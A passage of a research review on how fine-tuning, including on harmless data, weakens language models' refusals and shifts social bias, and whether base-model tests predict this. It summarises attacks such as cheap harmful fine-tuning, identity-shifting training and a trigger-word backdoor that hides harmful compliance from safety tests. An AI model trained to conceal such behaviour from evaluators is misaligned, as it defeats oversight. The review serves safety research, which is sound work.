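where θ stands for all the weights, f is the model's loss on safety examples (higher is worse), v is random noise and ρ sets its strength. A large gap means that small random changes do a lot of damage. They added noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and at the highest level they tried, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 8.3% to 22.3% according to one automated judge. The noise also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so it isn't a close imitation of fine-tuning, which usually leaves general ability in better shape.

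Margins and noise tests would improve on refusal rates alone. But a margin only measures how large a shift the model can withstand, and the size of the shift depends on the downstream developer's data and settings. A model can also resist one kind of training and be vulnerable to another. Of the four models in the experiment by Perin and colleagues, the Llama-2 model with more safety training had the lowest compliance rate after training on maths (11%) and on Alpaca, another set of ordinary instructions (32%). It had the highest rate, 84.3%, after an attack that trains the model to take on a new identity, so no single margin could rank the four models correctly for all three kinds of training.

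Guo and colleagues found a case in which LoRA fine-tuning reversed which models scored as safer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6.2% of harmful requests, and two versions with extra safety training complied with none. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the original complied with 2.4% and the other two with 24.5% and 11%. These are averages of only two runs, and full fine-tuning produced yet another order.

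### Why random updates should be almost harmless

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tried to prove that harmless fine-tuning must damage safety under certain conditions. They measure safety as u, the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. If θ* is the base model's setting of the weights and Δθ is the change from fine-tuning, the alignment loss is u(θ*) − u(θ* + Δθ). For small changes this is approximately

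alignment loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column per weight. F records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond when the weights move in each direction. The formula has no term proportional to Δθ itself because Springer and colleagues assume that the base model already gives the ideal answers. It therefore sits at the top of a hill, where the ground is level, and a small step in any direction can only lose height.

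Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and F has a curvature of 100 along y and 0 along x. For a step of 0.1 along y, the quadratic term is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. For the same step along x, it is 0. In a real model, the d directions with the highest curvature make up what Springer and colleagues call the alignment sensitivity subspace, and d is much smaller than the number of weights, n.

If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, almost none of the movement would lie in this subspace. By symmetry, each of the n directions accounts for an average of 1/n of the squared length of a random step, so the d sensitive directions together account for about d/n. With seven billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, that is one part in 70 million. The expected alignment loss from a random step of length η is η²/(2n) times the sum of all the curvatures, which is tiny when n is in the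 billions.

Experiments contradict this prediction, since harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Springer and colleagues attribute the error to two of the prediction's assumptions. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its task, so its direction is far from random, and the sensitive directions change as the weights change.

The same mathematics exposes a weakness in noise tests. For small noise around such a starting point, the average damage depends only on the sum of the curvatures. A model with one direction of curvature 100 therefore gets the same result as a model with a hundred directions of curvature 1. But a step of length 1 along the most sharply curved direction causes damage of 50 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, and fine-tuning might take that step.

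### The Alignment Instability Condition

If the task's gradient points partly into the sensitive subspace from the start, the weights move into that subspace at a steady rate, and the loss grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues focus more on tasks whose first steps look safe. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. In these, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning task at the starting point, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive subspace.

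1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions hold nearly all the curvature. Each of the top d has a curvature of at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task's gradient almost misses the sensitive subspace at first, so the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace as training proceeds. Formally, the length of F^½P(∇g)g is at least γ, where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

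The two-weight model shows how training can start in a safe direction and then turn away from it. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy, with both weights starting at 0. At that point only x affects the loss to first order, so the first step is entirely in the safe direction. Once x has grown, raising y also reduces the loss because of the term xy, so training starts to increase y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2.

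| Training time t | x | y | Alignment loss, ½ × 100 × y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Each doubling of the time multiplies the loss by 16. A filter that inspected only the first gradient would have found nothing wrong.

In the general case, the movement into the sensitive subspace, weighted by curvature, is at least about γt²/2 once this bending outweighs the small initial overlap. Squaring that and halving it gives a lower bound on the alignment loss:

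alignment loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8, approximately

Doubling the time t multiplies the lower bound γ²t⁴/8 by 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81. The actual loss can grow more slowly or more quickly than the bound, as long as it stays above it.

Springer and colleagues conclude that damage is "structurally inevitable" when the condition holds. They also argue that a common defence, removing the part of each update that points into a fixed set of sensitive directions, can help only temporarily.

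### Weak points in the proof

The most important assumption is that the base model starts out optimally safe. Real base models, such as the Llama model that complied with 6.2% of harmful requests, aren't optimal, so fine-tuning can make them safer as well as less safe. The assumption rules out any improvement in safety, although fine-tuning sometimes produces one, as it did for the UltraMedical models. An appendix offers a weaker assumption, but it still requires every sufficiently small step to reduce safety by at least roughly as much as the quadratic formula predicts. This also rules out a starting point from which safety could improve steadily.

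The proof also has a gap at small t. The quadratic formula is an approximation whose error may be as large as a constant times the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the proof gives a lower bound of roughly γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³ for some constant C. When t is small, the t³ term dominates and the bound is negative, so it gives no information about the loss. If γ and C are both 1, the bound stays negative until t reaches 8, but the approximations behind the proof are reliable only when t is small. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic. Fourth-power growth may well occur in real models, but the proof as written does not establish it for all of them.

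The sensitive directions can also rotate during training. In another appendix, Springer and colleagues find that this rotation subtracts a term proportional to t² from the drift, so the term can grow as fast as the drift itself. The fourth-power result holds only if the coupling is strong enough relative to the rotation. Otherwise the path and the safe region might bend together.

Even where the theorem applies, it covers only an initial period of unspecified length, and it assumes that training takes infinitely small steps. A supplier's training program takes finite steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales them, and may pass through the data several times. Log-probability can also fall without changing any refusals. When model B's margin drops from 5 to 4, refusing becomes slightly less probable, but the model still refuses everything.

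### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first checked whether a few directions hold most of the curvature. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions and found that curvature dropped sharply after the first few directions. The sample size may explain part of this drop, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with nonzero curvature. But other evidence supports the idea. Perin and colleagues found that the six strongest directions in each matrix's safety update were enough to bring one Llama-2 model's harmful compliance to within a percentage point of its fully safety-trained level. Seth and colleagues, however, cite a finding that safety and capability updates are not linearly separable, which suggests that the sensitive directions may also serve ordinary tasks.

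In the main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, and an automated judge scored the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the results for five of the datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
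| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected as risky | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

According to the paper, all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama LoRA runs ended at 1.10, just below the base model's 1.11. The two base models had similar scores, but LoRA training on the same type of maths problem raised one model's score to 3.63 and left the other's unchanged.

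To explain such differences, Springer and colleagues calculated an "overlap score" by putting each model's actual weight change into the quadratic formula. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, although it missed the risky Alpaca selection. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harmfulness. They suspect that the cause is either the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found or curvature effects that the score leaves out. Because the score requires the fine-tuned weights, a developer can calculate it before running a safety test but not before fine-tuning.

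The experiment supports the idea that movement in sensitive directions is dangerous, at least with full fine-tuning, but it does not test the more distinctive part of the theory. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling γ, which they say would take too much computation, and they did not check whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

### Do particular examples do the damage?

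An older explanation puts the blame on individual training examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started from a standard approximation. One training step on example z reduces the loss on another example z′ by about

η × ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

where η is the learning rate, g is an example's gradient and the brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions. If z is a harmless list of recipes and z′ is a harmful answer, a positive result means that training on the recipes makes the harmful answer more likely.

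The researchers averaged the gradients of ten harmful answers, and separately those of safe answers to the same requests. They scored each harmless example's risk as its gradient's similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the safe average. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had complied fully with none of the harmful test requests, on 100 Alpaca examples at a time. After training on the 100 riskiest examples, the model complied fully with 66.5% of the requests, compared with 13% for random examples and 3.8% for the lowest-scoring ones. The riskiest harmless examples therefore did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which led to 65.8% compliance. Many of these harmless examples were lists, bullet points or maths.

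The ranking failed without the safe answers. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the top 100 produced 46.6% compliance and the bottom 100 produced 53.1%. They suspect that other factors, which this measure doesn't capture, can also weaken safety. In related work, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) constructs harmless requests that a model at first refuses, pairs them with ordinary answers, and studies when the new willingness to answer carries over to harmful requests.

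Guo and colleagues tested whether removing training examples with conflicting gradients would protect a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training on the 100 lowest-conflict Alpaca examples. The models still complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

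This is weaker evidence against He and colleagues than it looks, because Guo and colleagues describe a ranking that compared examples only with harmful answers. Its bottom group did about as much damage as the bottom group in the one-sided ranking that had already failed. But Guo and colleagues also tried a second selection method from other researchers, and its lowest-conflict examples produced 62% to 71% compliance. Removing flagged examples is therefore not a dependable safeguard, at least with these filters.

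### Gradual drift and sudden collapse

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned a model on harmless data and measured how far its weights moved along two directions throughout training. The danger direction was the change in weights when they fine-tuned the same original model on harmful answers, and the safety direction was the change when they trained it to prefer safe answers.

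When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. As the movement along the danger direction grew from 0 to 6, an automated safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed. This fits the margin example, in which refusals hold until the shift has used up most of the margin. Llama-3.1's safety score, however, fell more evenly during fine-tuning on Alpaca.

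Wang and colleagues produced the danger direction with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. They used the same kind of training for the harmless data but a different method for the safety direction. Some of the shared movement might therefore come from learning to copy answers in general. Deliberately moving the weights along the danger direction did make the model less safe, which is evidence that the direction matters, but a comparison with directions from other harmless datasets would help to separate the effect on safety from the general effect of learning to copy answers.

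Wang and colleagues also tried the gradient ranking of He and colleagues on groups of 1,000 examples across the full range of risk. Compliance fell steadily from the highest-risk group to the lowest in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. On Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the group ranked riskiest produced 3.5% compliance and the middle group 38.7%. He and colleagues designed the method to pick out 100 extreme examples using gradients from the start of training, so this was a harder task. The drift-based ranking did better, but its results also depended on which weights the researchers used to compute the gradients.

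### Intact recognition, broken routing

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the step that turns recognition into refusal. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last before it produced a token. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher.

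They then copied the internal state at the start of an answer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying it after the final layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Almost all the model does after that layer is convert the state into token scores, so copying the state there nearly guarantees the same output. The much smaller effect of copying it at earlier layers is better evidence that the damage lies late in the network.

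This explanation also fits how easily safety behaviour can be restored. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. But this opening might also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the result is weak evidence that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

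Some of these findings conflict with the theory of Springer and colleagues, which places safety in sharply curved directions from the start. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made the curvature roughly a hundred times smaller in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer. The rise might be an effect of failing refusals, because the curvature measure uses the gradients of refusal answers, which are close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain.

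The explanations also differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | If a developer removes the riskiest examples | As training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | Refusals mostly survive | Damage begins with the first conflicting examples |
| Curvature coupling | Damage can still build up | Movement into sensitive directions starts slowly and accelerates |
| Cumulative drift | Damage falls as far as drift falls | Refusals may hold for a while and then collapse |
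| Disrupted routing | Refusals can still fail | Refusals fail early, while most knowledge survives |

The drift that Wang and colleagues measured was fast at first and then slowed, which is the opposite of what curvature coupling predicts. Their danger directions aren't the high-curvature directions in the theorem, so this result doesn't refute the theorem. The explanations may also be partly compatible, since conflicting examples could speed up a drift that mainly affects the last layers.

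### From possible damage to a forecast

The margin example shows, without relying on the disputed geometry, that a perfect base-model score does not guarantee a safe adapted model. But a small update can do only limited damage. A model's scores change continuously with its weights, so a model with positive margins on a set of prompts will keep refusing those prompts if the update is small enough. In the quadratic approximation, an update of length s raises the loss by at most ½ × λₘₐₓ × s², where λₘₐₓ is the largest curvature. With a largest curvature of 100 and a cap of 0.01 on the length, the increase would be at most 0.005. Nobody can enforce such a cap on weights that people have downloaded. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could enforce one, though it might also prevent customers from teaching the model much.

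A forecast for one particular product needs more than that. The fourth-power bound contains γ, which depends on the fine-tuning task as well as the model, and the bound is useful only to someone who knows something about the error terms and how long the approximation holds. Even an accurate lower bound would not limit how much worse the damage could be. In the hospital example, the upstream developer could not calculate γ without the supplier's confidential notes. The supplier has the notes, but would find it far easier to fine-tune the model and test the result.

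## Experiments on social bias before and after fine-tuning

Researchers who study social bias were the first to test systematically whether measurements of a general model carry over to the systems built from it. Social bias here means treating or describing people differently because of their gender, race, religion or a similar trait. The early experiments used models that few people would build products on now, but they exposed a problem that also affects safety tests. The general model's score can fail to predict the finished product's score either because fine-tuning changed the model or because the two tests measure different things.

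### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Researchers measure intrinsic bias in the model itself, or in its representations of words, and extrinsic bias in how a system performs a particular task. An intrinsic test might check whether the vector for "engineer" is closer to the vectors for male words than to those for female words. An extrinsic test of a program that screens job applications might compare how often it rejects qualified women and qualified men.

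Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, describe how "intrinsic" at first covered only a model's internal numbers, and later also the probabilities it gives to stereotyped sentences. Some researchers now use the word for any test run before fine-tuning, which would include measuring a base model's refusal rate.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the most common intrinsic measure of the time, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It was designed for word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. For a word w, a list A of male words and a list B of female words, WEAT first computes

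s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over A, b runs over B, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The tester adds up s(w) for one set of words, such as career words, and subtracts the total for another set, such as family words.

If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female words, its score is 0.2. If "wedding" has average similarities of 0.3 and 0.6, its score is −0.3. With only these two words, the result is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. A positive result means the vectors link careers with men and families with women. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the effect size that researchers usually report.

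WEAT was first used to show that word vectors reproduce associations psychologists had found in people. Researchers then used it to judge whether a set of vectors would make applications unfair. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether WEAT could predict this.

### The first tests, on word vectors

The researchers trained word vectors with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and used them in three kinds of system. One identified which person an English pronoun refers to, and the other two detected hate speech, one in English tweets and one in Spanish tweets. The researchers then made the vectors more or less biased, either by rebalancing their training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. After each change, they recalculated WEAT, retrained the system and measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers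 that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

Positive correlations appeared only in very restricted settings. The clearest was on the pronoun task with word2vec, where WEAT and the task tested nearly the same thing because both used common career words. Even on that task, fastText showed no significant correlation. For English hate speech, the correlation with recall was moderately positive when the researchers adjusted the vectors after training and moderately negative when they rebalanced the text. Spanish hate speech against women showed no positive correlation, and the few correlations for hate speech against migrants were probably noise.

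The word vectors stayed frozen while the rest of each network trained. WEAT therefore measured the same vectors that the finished systems used, and later changes to the vectors can't explain the poor correlation.

### Language models after fine-tuning

By 2022, researchers had moved on to masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. Developers normally fine-tuned these pre-trained models to classify text.

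Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, compared 28 models: seven such models and three "debiased" versions of each. They used three intrinsic measures, based on the probabilities of stereotyped sentences, and three extrinsic tasks, which were predicting occupations from biographies, rating sentence similarity, and judging whether one sentence implies another. For each pairing they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two measures rank the models identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

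With intrinsic scores from before fine-tuning, the nine values ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two were statistically significant. When the researchers took the intrinsic scores again on the fine-tuned models, the values ranged from −0.17 to 0.38, and one was significant, so the measures mostly disagreed even for models already trained on the task. However, 21 of the 28 models are variants of the other seven, so the 28 are not independent cases.

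Debiasing lowered the intrinsic scores but often raised bias on the biography and implication tasks. When Kaneko and colleagues tracked two of the models over 5,500 steps of fine-tuning, extrinsic bias increased in both the original and debiased versions. They attribute this partly to biased training text and partly to biased labels. For example, if "a nurse is walking" is labeled as implying "a woman is walking", the model learns a stereotype even though neither sentence contains one.

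*The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, 2024) later compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the user puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The experiment tested eight small instruction-trained models with 16 examples in the prompt. The table gives the correlations between three intrinsic measures of gender bias and bias on three tasks.

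| Intrinsic measure | Correlations after fine-tuning | Correlations with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| StereoSet | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Multilingual Bias Evaluation | −0.02 to 0.12 | 0.29 to 0.35 |

The correlation was higher with prompting in all nine comparisons, which fits the idea that larger changes to the model make earlier measurements less useful. But with eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none came close. The nine comparisons also use the same eight models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent comparisons would be. The largest model had about 256 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a current chat model.

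### How much comes from the fine-tuning data

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, which is that stereotypes learned in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on later tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

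Across the 28 occupations, upstream and downstream bias had a correlation of 0.43. Bias could have passed from one stage to the next, or the pre-training text and the biographies could have contained the same stereotypes. A regression supported the second explanation. When the share of an occupation's biographies with she/her pronouns was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate on she/her biographies relative to he/him biographies was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in upstream bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

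Experiments that changed the model directly support this. However strongly Steed and colleagues debiased RoBERTa, the fine-tuned classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. They also trained a version from random weights, which could not inherit bias from pre-training. Its pattern of bias across occupations correlated with that of the pre-trained version at 0.93. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64.

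Pre-training still affected bias toward groups that the fine-tuning data didn't mention. When the researchers deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned certain identity groups, the model with random starting weights lost its old pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09 with the original), while the pre-trained one kept it (0.93). The pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic. A developer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model will treat a group fairly just because the fine-tuning data never mentions that group.

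Balancing the biographies by pronoun didn't help either, probably because other words still signalled gender. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the experiment with BERT and got the same result from balancing. They then removed from the biographies the 75 words whose vectors were closest to "he" and "she". After fine-tuning on the edited text, the pre-trained model was less biased for every occupation. In the abstract, they attribute a significant effect to "slight changes to co-occurrence rates", but their experiments reduced bias by removing the proxy words, not by simple rebalancing.

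Image models gave a similar result. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained one model to tell men from women and others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned each model to detect 11 other features, using 1,024 images per feature. Starting from the gender model produced more biased results for four of the 11. The effect was stronger when a feature was hard to see and closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data, and it faded with more data. It was gone by about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

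Small changes to the fine-tuning images removed much of the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the gap between women and men in false positives was 0.46. Raising the share to 30% cut the gap to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 0.05 with a small loss.

Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they suggest that another group found more persistent bias because it had frozen some layers. This comparison doesn't show whether LoRA would also preserve bias, because LoRA freezes the original weights but can still change the output of every layer.

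If these results hold for current models, testing a model before fine-tuning misses a large part of what makes a product biased. If the hospital's old notes attributed women's chest pain to anxiety more often than men's, the note-writer could learn that pattern from the supplier's data even if the chat model scored perfectly on a bias test. The results don't automatically extend to refusals, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

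### Whether the measures are to blame

Some researchers think the correlations are weak mostly because the measures are poor. WEAT results depend heavily on which words are chosen and how common they are. Many studies also used one kind of score before fine-tuning and a quite different kind afterwards.

Lum and colleagues compared standard bias tests with more realistic writing tasks, using seven instruction-trained models without fine-tuning them further. They gave the models three standard tests, then asked them to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, when chance would give three. The writing tasks also largely gave conflicting results, so a test based on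 one realistic use isn't necessarily a good guide to another.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tried to remove the mismatch by using the same measure throughout. They gave Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models sentences containing a pronoun and two occupations, and recorded how much more often each model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They then compared the bias in the models' raw next-word preferences with the bias in their answers to prompted questions. For gender, the correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

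Prompting doesn't alter weights, so these results provide little evidence about fine-tuning. A second comparison, before and after instruction training, is more relevant because that training does alter weights. Instruction training reduced bias somewhat, but the correlation between scores before and after it was above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon.

These correlations measure something different from those in the 2022 study of 28 models. Sivakumar and colleagues correlated scores across 40 occupations within one model, so a high value means the model kept the same pattern of stereotypes. If adaptation halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the least biased one stays the least biased, and the same paper's overall bias scores (0% is ideal) give less reason to think it does.

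| Model | Raw preferences | With three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

The best model stayed the best, but the worst became second best. Four models are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen.

Bias sometimes persists through fine-tuning. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some fine-tuning studies and stronger ones for prompting and for models that summarise text. Reductions in bias may also persist. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that they did in models fine-tuned first to reduce bias and then for another task. Kaneko and colleagues dispute how general that finding is, because they saw debiased models relearn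 bias across more models and measures.

### Results on recent models

Measures of bias still disagree in better models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. When forced to guess, Gemini gave elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones. But when the models scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places and similar decisions, the surnames made almost no difference. The correlation between association and decision bias was 0.2 and not significant. Because decision effects were close to zero in nearly every model, the association scores had little to predict, so the study is better evidence that a strong association can exist without much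 decision bias than that the two are unrelated. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, likewise found that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether it would produce that stereotype when completing text.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared pre-trained checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families with the versions that their developers had trained further for release. The later training left bias in largely the same places inside the network. It changed the strength of stereotyped preferences only modestly, and the direction of the change varied with the model and the type of bias. This supports the view that later training by the original developer tends to reshape existing bias rather than replace it, but a downstream developer who fine-tunes on narrower data might get a different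 result.

LoRA can also move bias in opposite directions in different models. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used it to try to bring models' answers closer to those of particular groups of people. Averaged over five target groups, the mismatch fell by 16.8% in Bielik-11B and rose by 13.9% in Qwen3-4B, although the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

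Better intrinsic measures may be possible. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compared shifts in a model's internal bias with changes in the bias of its output, and found that the two were related after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. A developer could use such a measure to check an adapted model without relying only on its answers. But like the overlap score of Springer and colleagues, it requires the fine-tuned weights, so an upstream developer can't use it to forecast bias before fine-tuning.

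## Experiments with harmless training data

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing like the stereotypes that caused much of the bias in the earlier experiments. Most controlled experiments since 2023 have found this, but their results differ on how much refusals weaken and in which models. The base model's score has usually been a poor predictor of either.

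### The first results

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show the effect. They applied full fine-tuning to Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, which kept the weights private and let customers choose only the number of passes through the data. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, now known as HEx-PHI, in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that received a 5.

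The first experiments used deliberately harmful data. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes through ten harmful requests with compliant answers raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. The same training raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in five updates to the weights.

The harmless data came from Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. The researchers trained each model for one pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

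| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A model's starting rate varies slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt for each dataset before and after training, so the prompt does not explain the increases.

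GPT-3.5 Turbo had the higher rate both before and after training, but two models trained in different ways aren't enough to establish a pattern. A rate near zero before training did not guarantee safety afterwards. In further Alpaca runs on Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken it further, probably because overfitting also made the model worse at answering harmful requests.

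Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. Adding 250 of them reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. In a policy brief on these experiments, Stanford HAI argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

Testing the finished model has limits too, because a malicious supplier can hide harmful behavior from the tests. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when three trigger words followed them. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them.

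### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Later researchers confirmed the basic finding, and *Objective Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which harmless datasets left models easier to attack. Some kinds of harmless data do far more damage than others. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning seven chat models on general instruction data and on data for a single task, such as school maths.

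Among the instruction datasets, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15 of 21. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. The single-task datasets mostly changed compliance by no more than a few points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

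LoRA weakened refusals less than full fine-tuning, after which models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. This agrees with the evidence that LoRA usually disturbs existing abilities less.

The results for maths data vary too much to support a general rule that narrow data are safe, so a supplier cannot infer from the narrowness of the hospital's clinical notes that training on them is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

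### Sixteen adapted models

Seth and colleagues used their SafeTune library to fine-tune four safety-trained models on up to five kinds of harmless data. Each run made one pass over the data, using rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices and a learning rate of 0.00002. The table gives the mean refusal rate over their seven sets of harmful requests. The figures after training come from adding each reported change to the base score.

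| Base model | Before | After maths | After code | After Dolly | After medical | After legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% | – | – |

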